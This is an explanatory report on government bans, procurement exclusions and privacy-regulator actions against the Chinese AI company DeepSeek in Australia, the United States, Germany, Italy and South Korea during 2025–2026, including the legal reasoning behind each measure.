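# Western restrictions on DeepSeek and its spread in developing nations, 2025–2026

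## What DeepSeek is and the three ways to use it

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company that runs a free chatbot and publishes the models behind it for anyone to download. Since January 2025, governments in Australia, the United States, South Korea and elsewhere have banned it from official computers, and privacy regulators in Europe have tried to stop the chatbot from collecting residents' data. Meanwhile, Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek was gaining users in Africa and in countries that American AI services do not reach, such as Russia and Cuba.

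"DeepSeek" can refer to a company, a phone app, a paid service for software developers or a set of very large files. An order against one of these may not affect the others.

### The company and its models

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with the fund's money. Few people outside the field had heard of it until 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a "reasoning" model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Inside Global Tech, a technology law blog, reported the following month that DeepSeek claimed R1 performed on a par with the leading models and had needed less than $6 million worth of computing power, from older and weaker chips. Some people in the industry doubted this. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app was the top free app in Apple's US store. The same day, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, lost more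 than a sixth of its market value.

R1 is now several generations old. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 series, which consisted of the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which outperformed V4-Pro in the company's tests. Four days later it began sending all V4-Pro requests to the new model, which it plans to do until it releases V4.1-Pro. DeepSeek's (2026) release list for developers, last updated on 13 November, does not include V4.1-Pro. The company's main model in early December 2026 is therefore V4.1-Flash, in a version updated on 17 October.

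DeepSeek was High-Flyer's property in early 2025, but that description has been out of date since the company first took outside money in June 2026. It raised around 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from Liang personally, at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion), according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round in the autumn valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The largest contributors were the internet group Tencent and the battery maker CATL, both of which had also invested in June, according to company records summarised in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Two state-owned telecoms companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, also took part.

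郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that investors in the second round together received about 17% of DeepSeek, which they hold through a partnership without voting rights. State capital made up 27% of the round, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), which works out to less than 5% of the company. Liang still owns about two thirds of DeepSeek and controls it. The ownership split has limited bearing on who can access users' data, because DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company with servers in China and is subject to Chinese law regardless of who owns its shares.

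### One question, three routes

Suppose an accountant in Munich wants help with a letter to a client who has stopped paying. The accountant types in the client's name, the size of the debt and the client's excuse, a long illness.

If the accountant uses the DeepSeek app, on a phone or on the web, the text goes to DeepSeek's servers in China, where the model runs and generates the answer. No European subsidiary is involved. DeepSeek's staff can read the text, as can the contractors and sister companies that process it for DeepSeek, and Chinese authorities can ask for it.

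Both Chinese law and the GDPR apply to the accountant's question. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, explains that DeepSeek must therefore have a valid legal basis for using its European users' data, tell them clearly how it uses the data, keep the data adequately secure, and have a representative in the EU, whom it appointed only in late May 2025. He also argues that the GDPR's chapter on "transfers" abroad does not apply when users send their data directly to the Chinese company, because nobody in Europe exports it. DeepSeek's other duties apply whether or not he is right. The harder problem for a German regulator is enforcing them against a company with no office in Europe.

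The second way to use DeepSeek is through its API (application programming interface), a paid connection that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get answers back. Instead of opening the DeepSeek app, the accountant clicks a button for drafting letters in the firm's bookkeeping program, whose maker, say a company in Hamburg, buys the drafting from DeepSeek. The service is very cheap. Developers pay by the token, a fragment of text usually shorter than a word. The off-peak price is 15 cents per million tokens of new input and 60 cents per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*), so a one-page letter costs a small fraction of a cent.

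The text now passes through Hamburg on its way to China, so two companies can read it, and the accountant may know about only one of them. DeepSeek's privacy policy expressly excludes people in this position, and DeepSeek makes the developer responsible for telling them what happens to their data. Chinese law applies to the copy that reaches DeepSeek, but the GDPR applies in full to the Hamburg firm. When the firm sends the text to China, that looks like a transfer in the strict sense, even on Christakis's reading. A regulator who objects also has a company in the EU that it can fine.

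The third route needs no connection to DeepSeek. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and DeepSeek publishes them. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) contrasts such open weights with closed models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which run on their developers' servers and which customers pay to use. Anyone can download the weights of V4.1-Flash from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under a licence that permits commercial use. If the accountant's firm does so and runs the model on its own server, the question stays within the firm, and DeepSeek has no way of knowing that anyone asked it. German and EU law apply to whatever the firm does with the text, and DeepSeek would have nothing to hand over if a Chinese agency demanded it.

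Few small firms will do this. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, so even at one byte each the weights take up about 550 gigabytes, and running them at a useful speed takes a server full of specialised chips. A firm is more likely to rent the model from a hosting company. The host can then read the text, and the law of its country applies, such as American law for an American host. Most of the advantage is lost if the host is Chinese. Christakis points out that the security weaknesses and political censorship testers found in DeepSeek's models remain wherever the models run.

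The label on a product is therefore a poor guide to where its users' text goes. A program that advertises "DeepSeek inside" may send that text to servers in China or Virginia, or may not send it anywhere.

### What DeepSeek collects and keeps

In the app's privacy policy, last updated on 10 February, DeepSeek (2026) states that it will "directly collect, process and store" personal data in China. The data include account details, everything the user types, device and network information, activity logs and location. The company's list in early 2025 was more specific, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data* picked out dates of birth, phone numbers, passwords and keystrokes.

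It is not quite clear when users could first have learned where DeepSeek stored their data. According to Christakis, the December 2024 policy did not specify this, and an update on 14 February 2025 disclosed it. But a Fortune (2025) report from 5 February had already cited DeepSeek's acknowledgement that it stored data on servers in China, so the disclosure seems to be older than Christakis suggests.

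DeepSeek uses the data to run the service and train its models, though Christakis notes that users in the EU may opt out of training. It keeps what people type for as long as they have an account, unless they delete their chat history. It reserves the right to share data with its contractors, with other companies in its group and, where it believes in good faith that this is necessary, with law enforcement agencies and public authorities. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information, including health information, so the accountant who mentioned the client's illness went against that request.

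Much of this also appears in the policies of American chatbots. OpenAI, for example, stores prompts, trains on many of them unless the user opts out, and discloses data to authorities in some circumstances. DeepSeek differs in which authorities can request its data and how free it is to refuse.

### What Chinese authorities can demand

The law Western officials cite most often is China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret whatever they learn of that work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request such help. Under Article 28, people who obstruct the agencies risk up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires cooperation when police or state security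 bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation.

How far these duties go is disputed. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) reads them broadly. In its order against DeepSeek, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the department describes a legal system that gives "extensive authority to government cyber and intelligence functions to access private company infrastructure". Others read Article 7 as a general statement of civic duty, not a warrant to seize data. They point to the words "in accordance with the law" and to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Beijing takes a similar position. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025, when the first bans came in, that the government had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data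 illegally and never would.

That assurance covers less than it seems to. The main worry about DeepSeek is that Beijing could demand data the company already gathers with its users' formal agreement, rather than order it to gather data unlawfully. Such a demand could be entirely lawful in China, and a company there has little prospect of fighting it in court.

The American case rests on China's legal power and opportunity to obtain data, and does not depend on any recorded instance of Chinese agencies reading foreigners' chats. DHS wrote that prompts from government staff "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China, and that such data could yield intelligence. The lack of a public example would prove little, since Article 7 makes cooperation secret. Someone who handles government papers has good reason to avoid DeepSeek because of this risk, but it is much less obvious that a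 student who wants help with an essay should do the same.

### Three kinds of restriction

Governments have responded with three different instruments, and each bears on a different part of what "DeepSeek" means.

The most common restriction is the government-system ban, which keeps a product off official devices and networks but leaves private use legal. Texas became the first American state to issue one on 31 January 2025, and Australia's national government followed within days. These bans protect the information officials type into the product. They most affect the app, which any employee can install in a minute without asking permission.

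Privacy regulators have tried to protect everybody else. They also target the app, but they do so because DeepSeek collects personal data from the public through it. Italy's regulator imposed a ban within 72 hours. In South Korea, as Christakis recounts, the company suspended its service, made changes and returned within ten weeks. These measures bind DeepSeek and not its users. They also have little bearing on a copy of the weights running on a server in Munich, because DeepSeek collects no data from it.

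Exclusion from public procurement goes further. DHS's "exclusion and removal order", issued under a 2018 supply-chain security law, bars federal civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek's products and tells them to remove any they have, unless they obtain an exception. DHS signed the order in July 2026 but made it public only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, The Korea Times reported in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

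The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That includes the bookkeeping program that calls DeepSeek's API and, apparently, one that runs the open weights on an American server. The second program sends no text to China, so fear of Chinese access to data cannot justify including it. DHS gives a separate reason, that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Whether that is a good reason depends on what testers have found. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the order without addressing these distinctions, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security".

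### Timeline

- 17 July 2023: Liang Wenfeng founds DeepSeek in Hangzhou.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, and its app tops Apple's American download chart within a week.
- 30 January 2025: Italy's data protection authority bans DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data.
- 4 February 2025: Australia orders DeepSeek off all federal government systems and devices.
- February 2025: South Korea restricts DeepSeek on government computers, and the company suspends its service there.
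- June 2025: Berlin's data protection commissioner asks Apple and Google to remove the app, and both decline.
- December 2025: A US defence law orders DeepSeek off military and intelligence systems.
- January 2026: Microsoft reports DeepSeek's growth in Africa and in countries without American AI services.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek releases a preview of its V4 models.
- 24 July 2026: DHS issues its exclusion and removal order without publishing it.
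- 10 September 2026: DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash, which replaces V4-Pro as its main model.
- 20 October 2026: DHS publishes the July order in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

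## Australia's ban on government systems

On 4 February 2025, fifteen days after DeepSeek released R1, Stephanie Foster, the secretary and most senior official of Australia's Department of Home Affairs, ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. The order took effect at 10.30 that night, according to SBS News' *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government devices*. It did not need a vote in parliament. Under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rulebook, the secretary can issue directions after considering advice from the government's technical authorities, and the head of each agency must follow those directions, according to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*.

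### What the direction requires

Direction 001-2025 binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which are roughly the departments and agencies that are part of the federal government itself. It also covers politicians and their staff, according to Startup Daily's *Chinese gen AI app DeepSeek has been banned from Australian government devices* (2025). Agencies must stop anyone from installing DeepSeek's products or opening its web services, including the browser version of the chatbot, on government systems and devices, and must remove any copies they find. Packham (2025) noted in *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* that each agency must report to Home Affairs that it has complied.

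An agency may keep DeepSeek only for a limited time, and only where it needs it for national security or regulatory work, which includes law enforcement. A police unit that studies how criminals use the chatbot might qualify, but a department that wants it for translation would not. The rule for TikTok is looser. As *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices* points out, an agency's chief security officer can approve TikTok for any "legitimate business reason" if the agency manages the risks. The difference makes some sense, because a press office that wants to reach TikTok's audience has to use TikTok, whereas many other chatbots can draft a press release.

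It is less clear whether an agency may run DeepSeek's open weights on its own computers. Home Affairs' public summary does not mention the question. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4*, which repeats much of the federal wording, covers everything DeepSeek or its affiliates supply "directly or indirectly", but exempts open-source language models if an agency runs them locally, takes precautions and can inspect the entire codebase. The last condition is awkward because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, which nobody can read like code. The Victorian Government's *Administrative Guideline* begins its definition of DeepSeek's products with the same words, so both states may have borrowed from the federal text. An exemption for locally run models would fit Foster's stated reason for the ban, DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data", because these models send the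 company no data.

### Where the ban stops

Public servants may still use DeepSeek on personal devices not connected to government networks, and the public may use it freely. Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices* reported that it was the most popular free app in Apple's Australian store on the morning after the ban. In the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Interview with Natalie Barr*, the television presenter asked Murray Watt, the employment minister, why an app too risky for the government was acceptable for the public. Watt replied that individuals could make their own choices, but that they could "read something into" the government's decision.

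The direction also exempts federal corporations, such as Australia Post, the public broadcasters ABC and SBS, and NBN Co, which operates the national broadband network, but several followed it anyway. The ABC blocked DeepSeek on 6 February and told staff it had assessed the risks and agreed with the direction, according to Information Age's *DeepSeek banned at NBN, ABC, AusPost*. NBN Co adopted the ban "after careful consideration". Australia Post also adopted it, citing its commitment to data security. Among telecoms companies, Optus blocked the service and Telstra limited access to it. TPG, which owns Vodafone in Australia, went further than the government by also advising staff against using DeepSeek in their private lives.

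Foster's order evidently influenced organisations well beyond the agencies it bound. Its wider influence is weaker evidence that DeepSeek is dangerous, because an organisation loses little by refusing a new chatbot when it has others. Lee Barney, TPG's head of technology security, described the choice similarly, saying it was not worth risking Australians' security "just to save a few bucks".

The ban did not cover companies that run power, communications, finance and transport. In a briefing the day after the ban, officials gave these companies "strong encouragement for similar action", a government source told Packham. The government could have imposed a ban on them under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, but chose not to.

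### The government's case

Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, called the approach "country-agnostic" and said that it dealt with risks to the government and what it owns. The reasons in Foster's direction did not name China but referred to the exposure of data to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government that conflict with Australian law", a general description of the worry about Chinese data-access law.

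Andrew Charlton, the government's special envoy for cybersecurity, warned more broadly that users might upload private information, receive inaccurate or misleading answers, or expose their systems to malware. But he presented these as risks of generative AI tools in general, and SBS News' *Chinese AI model banned from Australian government systems* reported that the government had not imposed a blanket ban on OpenAI's services. Only the concern about a foreign government explains why DeepSeek was treated differently.

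Justin Bassi, who heads the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, doubted that the policy was country-agnostic. He told Packham that the reason to worry about Chinese apps is that China's laws compel companies to share data with its intelligence services. Burke's description is defensible in the sense that Home Affairs can judge every supplier by whether a foreign government could order it to hand over Australian data outside normal legal process. A supplier's home country still largely determines the result. Chinese suppliers will tend to fail that test, but others may too. On 21 February Foster banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, citing "foreign interference, espionage and sabotage", as Startup Daily reported.

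A professor quoted in the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025) defended the ban on the simpler ground that government data should not be held offshore, whichever country holds it. The government does not follow that principle. According to Mallesons' *Not sensitive?*, later guidance from its Digital Transformation Agency lets public servants use public AI tools with routine information marked OFFICIAL, but not with anything more sensitive.

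The government published little of the evidence behind its decision. Ministers cited "risk and threat information" from the security agencies without describing it. In *Opening Statement*, delivered to a Senate committee on 24 February, Foster (2025) mentioned the DeepSeek and Kaspersky directions together and added only that they "seek to manage security risks to our systems".

The private security company CyberCX had been more forthcoming. Its *Risks of downloading or entering data into DeepSeek AI Assistant application* (dated 31 January 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025) judged it "almost certain" that DeepSeek and its users' data were subject to direction and control by the Chinese government. It also stated with high confidence that the app stored prompts in China, which DeepSeek acknowledges. The claim about control is a judgement about how power works in China, and testing the app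 could not confirm it.

The agencies may well have known more, and they have ordinary reasons to keep such information secret. Whether they did hardly matters for official devices, because the known risk justifies a ban with so few drawbacks. A ban on private use would need a stronger public case.

### The Huawei and TikTok precedents

DeepSeek was the third Chinese technology company to receive a major Australian veto on national security grounds, according to The Nightly's *Vodafone owner TPG bans workers from Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek*. In 2018 the government kept Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, out of 5G networks. Australia was among the first Western countries to take such a step, which infuriated Beijing. In guidance to telecoms companies that August, ministers warned against suppliers likely to be subject to "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government", without naming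 Huawei. Foster used the same phrase in 2025.

Like the DeepSeek ban, the TikTok ban of April 2023 was a direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) that applied to government devices and did not restrict public use. Several politicians joined TikTok themselves before the 2025 election.

For DeepSeek, the government used its argument against Huawei but imposed only a limited ban, as it had with TikTok. This makes some sense because a hostile supplier of mobile network equipment could harm the whole country. Everyone who makes a call depends on the network, even if they have never heard of the company that built it. A chatbot mainly exposes the people who type into it and those they write about, and most of them can avoid the risk by using something else.

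### Critics who wanted more

James Paterson, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, argued that if DeepSeek posed a risk to government users "then it's hardly safe for critical infrastructure either". He said Chinese government hackers were already scanning those networks for weaknesses to exploit in future sabotage. Bassi accepted that Beijing might value official communications more than the public's, but did not think this justified leaving infrastructure out of the ban.

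An engineer at a power company who pastes a network diagram into DeepSeek's chatbot could reveal information as useful to a saboteur as most government emails. It is hard to explain on security grounds alone why Australia only encouraged companies to block DeepSeek, although many large companies did so without an order.

Alastair MacGibbon of CyberCX wanted the ban to cover business generally. He told Packham that companies wanted to know the rules before they invested in a technology, and that the government should stop playing "whack-a-mole" with one Chinese product after another. A crackdown on everything connected to China, including cars, would be a very different policy from Foster's and would impose much larger costs. CyberCX sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking such threats seriously.

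The government mostly gave the public advice, urging people to review companies' privacy policies, CityNews reported. Jane Hume, the shadow finance minister, said that the average person would find it very difficult to judge the risk and asked for proper guidelines. Her complaint seems fair, because reading a privacy policy does not help much if the reader cannot tell how a foreign government might use the data. Watt promised further information. The privacy regulator expressed concern but decided not to investigate DeepSeek for the time being and monitored overseas regulators' actions, according to Sparke Helmore's *DeepSeek AI and the privacy dilemma*.

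Other critics feared that Australia would fall behind. Birt argued in *DeepSeek ban puts Australia at tech crossroads* that the country could help set international standards if it stopped "sitting on the fence" about new technologies. Trellis Data (2025), a Canberra AI company, used the ban to call for public investment in Australian AI, from which it stood to gain, and repeated an industry association's warning that Australia could become "a global laggard" in adopting the technology. These complaints are about what the government had failed to do besides the ban, since taking one chatbot off official computers does not stop anybody from building or using AI.

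### What has changed since

The states and territories soon imposed their own restrictions. New South Wales acted first, before the federal order, when its Department of Customer Service blocked DeepSeek on 30 January. South Australia acted on 5 February, and Queensland, Western Australia, Victoria and the two mainland territories followed, according to iTnews' *Most Australian states and territories ban DeepSeek*. Victoria's rules also covered personal devices that staff use for work. Tasmania was still considering its position, but its premier later issued a similar direction, according to a Tasmanian Government letter to officials.

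In October 2025 Foster moved from banning products one at a time to keeping a list. Direction 004-2025 requires agencies to follow a new Commonwealth Technology Standard, which includes a "Deny List". Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reported that agencies had until 31 October to remove everything on the list and must also remove any later additions. The only entries Home Affairs had made public were TikTok, DeepSeek and Kaspersky, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers*. The list partly addresses MacGibbon's complaint, because agencies now have a standing procedure for the next risky product. It can also affect government contractors, because the Digital Transformation Agency has written optional contract clauses that require suppliers to check their supply chains for banned AI, as Mallesons' *The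 DTA's model AI clauses* explains.

The original ban still stood in December 2026, but by then the debate had moved from the app to the models. In August Charlton, now an assistant minister, proposed that Australia adapt openly published models and run them in Australia. David Wroe of ASPI (2026) welcomed the plan but warned that the best open-weight models are Chinese and pose security risks. At a Senate hearing in October, local technology companies pressed the government to build domestic AI "from the ground up", according to *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* (Hendry, 2026).

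In November 2026 Trellis Data, one of the companies that had campaigned for Australian AI, released Agentaus 1, which it advertised as "sovereign" and "defence grade". Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reported that when ASPI tested Agentaus 1 with web search, reasoning and randomness switched off, the model refused some questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, denied that there were internment camps in Xinjiang, and gave some answers worded exactly or almost exactly like DeepSeek's. ASPI did not see the exact wording recur in the public web version, where users cannot switch off search or randomness.

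Trellis acknowledged that one of its models reuses DeepSeek's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. The company said that a tokeniser carries "no knowledge, no opinions", and that the version for national security clients had never used DeepSeek's. It did not comment when asked whether Agentaus 1 was built on DeepSeek. Trellis is right about tokenisers, so DeepSeek's cannot explain the answers about Xinjiang. ASPI thinks Trellis probably built on DeepSeek's model. Training on text generated by DeepSeek might produce similar results.

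Agentaus 1 runs on Australian servers, so even if ASPI is right, an agency that used it would not be sending its data to China, which was the risk Foster named in 2025. The agency might still get Beijing's account of Xinjiang, and the product is not on the list.

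## Privacy regulators in Germany, Italy and South Korea

Privacy regulators in 13 European countries looked into DeepSeek's app during 2025, by Christakis's count. Some did little more than issue warnings. Luxembourg's regulator told people never to enter personal or confidential data, and Lithuania's advised them to avoid the app or be extremely careful with it, according to Christakis and Raj's *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026). The regulators in Berlin, Rome and Seoul tried to change DeepSeek's practices, but only Seoul's got most of what it wanted.

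### Berlin's request to DeepSeek

Each German state has its own data protection authority. Ireland's regulator takes the lead on many American technology companies, but DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU, so it has no lead regulator there and any European regulator can act. Several German authorities opened a joint investigation on 14 February 2025, at first to find out whether DeepSeek had appointed a representative in the EU. Meike Kamp, Berlin's data protection commissioner, later argued that DeepSeek was sending data to China unlawfully.

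On 6 May Kamp asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from the German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, in coordination with the commissioners of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. Her office (BlnBDI) explained the decision the same day in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025).

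### Why the GDPR applies

The GDPR applies to DeepSeek under Article 3(2)(a), which covers services that foreign companies offer to people in the EU, even for free. The company must intend to serve people in the EU, so it is not enough that someone in Germany happens to find and use a foreign website. Kamp pointed out that both app stores offered DeepSeek to German users with a description in German, and that the app worked in German.

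DeepSeek claimed early on that EU law did not apply to it. Every regulator that considered the claim rejected it, according to Christakis and Raj.

### What the rules on transfers require

The GDPR is meant to keep personal data protected after it leaves the EU. The simplest way to allow transfers to a country is an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Companies can then send data there without special arrangements. The Commission has made no such decision for China.

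Without an adequacy decision, a company normally has to rely on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires it to provide "appropriate safeguards" and requires that the people concerned have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies. The usual safeguard is a standard contract, with wording approved by the Commission, in which the recipient promises to handle the data to European standards.

A contract binds the recipient but not the recipient's government. If local law lets the authorities override the contract, the sender has to add protection that works despite that law, or not send the data abroad. A company that only wants to store backups abroad can encrypt them and keep the key in Europe. This is much harder for a chatbot, because the model has to read a question to answer it.

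Kamp said that DeepSeek had not given her office "convincing evidence" that German users' data enjoyed equivalent protection in China. She added that Chinese authorities had extensive access rights to companies' data, and that users could not enforce their rights there as they could in the EU. The scope of those access powers is disputed, but Kamp did not have to settle the question because Article 46 required DeepSeek to show that the data was safe.

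### The dispute over the word "transfer"

Christakis argues that typing into DeepSeek's app is not a transfer, and that Kamp therefore relied on the wrong part of the GDPR. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set three conditions for a transfer. The GDPR must apply to the sender's handling of the data, the sender must pass the data to another organisation that processes it, and that organisation must be outside the EU. In the guidelines' first example, a foreign company collects data directly from people in the EU, and the rules on transfers do not apply.

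This seems right about the first step, when the user sends data to DeepSeek, but Kamp's complaint also covered the next one. Her press release stated that DeepSeek passes users' data to "Chinese data processors", meaning contractors that handle it on DeepSeek's behalf. Because the GDPR applies to DeepSeek and the contractors are separate companies outside the EU, this could be a transfer even under the guidelines' test. Using the app for work may also involve a transfer. An accountant who types in a client's debts is handling the client's data on the firm's behalf, so the firm may be transferring that data to DeepSeek.

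Christakis regards Italy's approach as more precise because its regulator treated storage in China as a breach of Article 32, on security, which applies whether or not data is transferred. The choice of article mattered more in Germany because Kamp had to persuade two other companies that DeepSeek was breaking the law.

### How an app became "illegal content"

Heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* noted that regulators usually punish GDPR breaches with fines and that blocking an app would be new. Matussek's *Apple, Google told DeepSeek app is illegal in Germany* reported that Kamp decided against a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. Apple and Google, however, have subsidiaries in Ireland that run their European app stores.

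Kamp approached those subsidiaries under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful service, so an app listing can qualify. Article 16 requires companies that host other people's content to let anyone report material as illegal. They must examine each report promptly, carefully and objectively, and tell whoever sent it what they decided and how to challenge the decision. They do not have to agree with the report, even if it comes from a public authority.

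A report can still put pressure on a platform. Platforms are not normally liable for illegal content they do not know about, but they may lose this protection if they learn of it from a report and leave it up. Under Article 16, a report gives a platform this knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Kamp's case depended on Chinese surveillance law, DeepSeek's safeguards and the meaning of "transfer", so Apple and Google could reasonably argue that it did not meet this condition.

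For these reasons, Kamp's report was not a ban. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) wrongly called it an order in the headline but correctly described a request in the text. People in Germany could lawfully download and use the app both before and after the report.

Christakis also objects to the use of Article 16 reports. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his argument that they press private companies to judge complex privacy disputes, and that an app could become "illegal" in one EU country but not in another. He would reserve the DSA for companies with no EU base that refuse to cooperate. Even then, he wants authorities to issue a formal, binding order under Article 9, which the platform can contest in court.

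An order would certainly be clearer, but Kamp may not have had the power to issue one. Article 9 governs the form of such orders, but the power to issue them has to come from another law. The GDPR's enforcement powers are directed at companies that process the data in question, while Apple and Google distribute DeepSeek's app but do not run its chatbot.

Kamp's office takes a broader view of what platforms must do after a report. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on unlawful personal data in an advertisement on an online marketplace. In a joint statement with Hamburg's regulator, BlnBDI (2025) argued that platforms must act immediately once someone points out such content, and that data protection authorities can order its deletion if they do not. This may help people whose details are advertised without permission, but it does not obviously help against DeepSeek's app, because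 the store listing contains no personal data and collection starts after someone installs the app.

### What Apple and Google decided

By August 2025 Google had said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple had not replied to Kamp, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Both companies eventually refused, as Kamp's annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*, records, but the report does not give their reasons.

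According to the report, Kamp planned to complain to the companies under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires platforms to reconsider their decisions through an internal complaints procedure. If that failed, she could take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21. The body's decisions are not binding, so neither step could force the companies to remove the app from their stores.

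No outcome of the complaint is public. Christakis and Raj gave the latest clear confirmation that both stores still offered the app in Germany, in January 2026. Nobody has announced its removal since, so it was probably still available there in late 2026.

TikTok's case suggests that an office in Europe would not have solved everything. Ireland's regulator, which is the lead regulator for TikTok, found the company's transfers of European users' data to China unlawful. In December 2025 the transfers were continuing while a court considered the matter, according to BlnBDI's *TikTok muss Nutzer:innen über Datenübermittlungen nach China informieren* (2025), but TikTok had to tell its users about them in the meantime. Kamp could not get DeepSeek to do even that, although DeepSeek's privacy policy says where it stores data.

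### Italy's block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster and directly approached the two companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot. On 28 January 2025 it asked them what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. It also asked whether they trained their models on personal data gathered from the web.

DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to. It said it had removed the app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of data. Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called this answer completely insufficient.

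The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) describes the checks it then made, which confirmed that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The website still worked and existing users could log in, although DeepSeek was limiting new registrations because of what it described as large-scale attacks on its services. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was "unquestionably" offering its service to people in Italy, and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing their data immediately.

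The order lists several breaches besides storing data in China. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had not explained the legal basis for each use of data, had no representative in the EU, and had failed to answer the regulator's main questions. Ignoring the order could lead to a fine or criminal penalties. The Garante adopted the order as an urgent measure and opened a full investigation at the same time.

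Unlike Kamp's report, the Garante's order was a prohibition, but it applied to DeepSeek, not to Italians or their internet providers. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app from the stores before the Garante acted, so the order's additional effect depended on whether DeepSeek also closed its website to Italian users.

The Garante had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023 over some of the same failings. It lifted that block within weeks, after OpenAI improved its privacy notices and gave users a way to keep their data out of training. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, though a court in Rome has since annulled the fine. DeepSeek's block was still in force in January 2026, a year after the order.

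On 14 February 2025 DeepSeek added a section for European users to its privacy policy that gave the legal basis for each use of their data and explained their rights. In May Greece's regulator ordered DeepSeek to appoint a representative in the EU. A week later DeepSeek named Prighter, a firm in Vienna, and the regulator closed that part of its investigation the following day.

### Italy's case over false answers

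In June 2025 another Italian authority, the AGCM, which enforces competition and consumer law, opened a case against DeepSeek. It alleged that DeepSeek did not clearly warn users about "hallucinations", answers that present false or invented information as fact. This could be an unfair commercial practice under Articles 20 to 22 of Italy's Consumer Code, according to ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial Intelligence*. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence* explains that DeepSeek had until then shown users only a generic notice.

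The AGCM settled the case on 16 December 2025 by accepting binding commitments from DeepSeek, and published the decision on 5 January 2026, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) reported. DeepSeek agreed to put warnings in Italian on its website and next to the chat, translate the relevant information, and train its staff in compliance. It also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations, although the AGCM accepted that nobody can yet prevent them entirely.

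The AGCM did not find that DeepSeek had broken the law and imposed no fine, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* reported that the authority could reopen the case and fine DeepSeek up to about $11.6 million if the company failed to carry out its commitments within 120 days.

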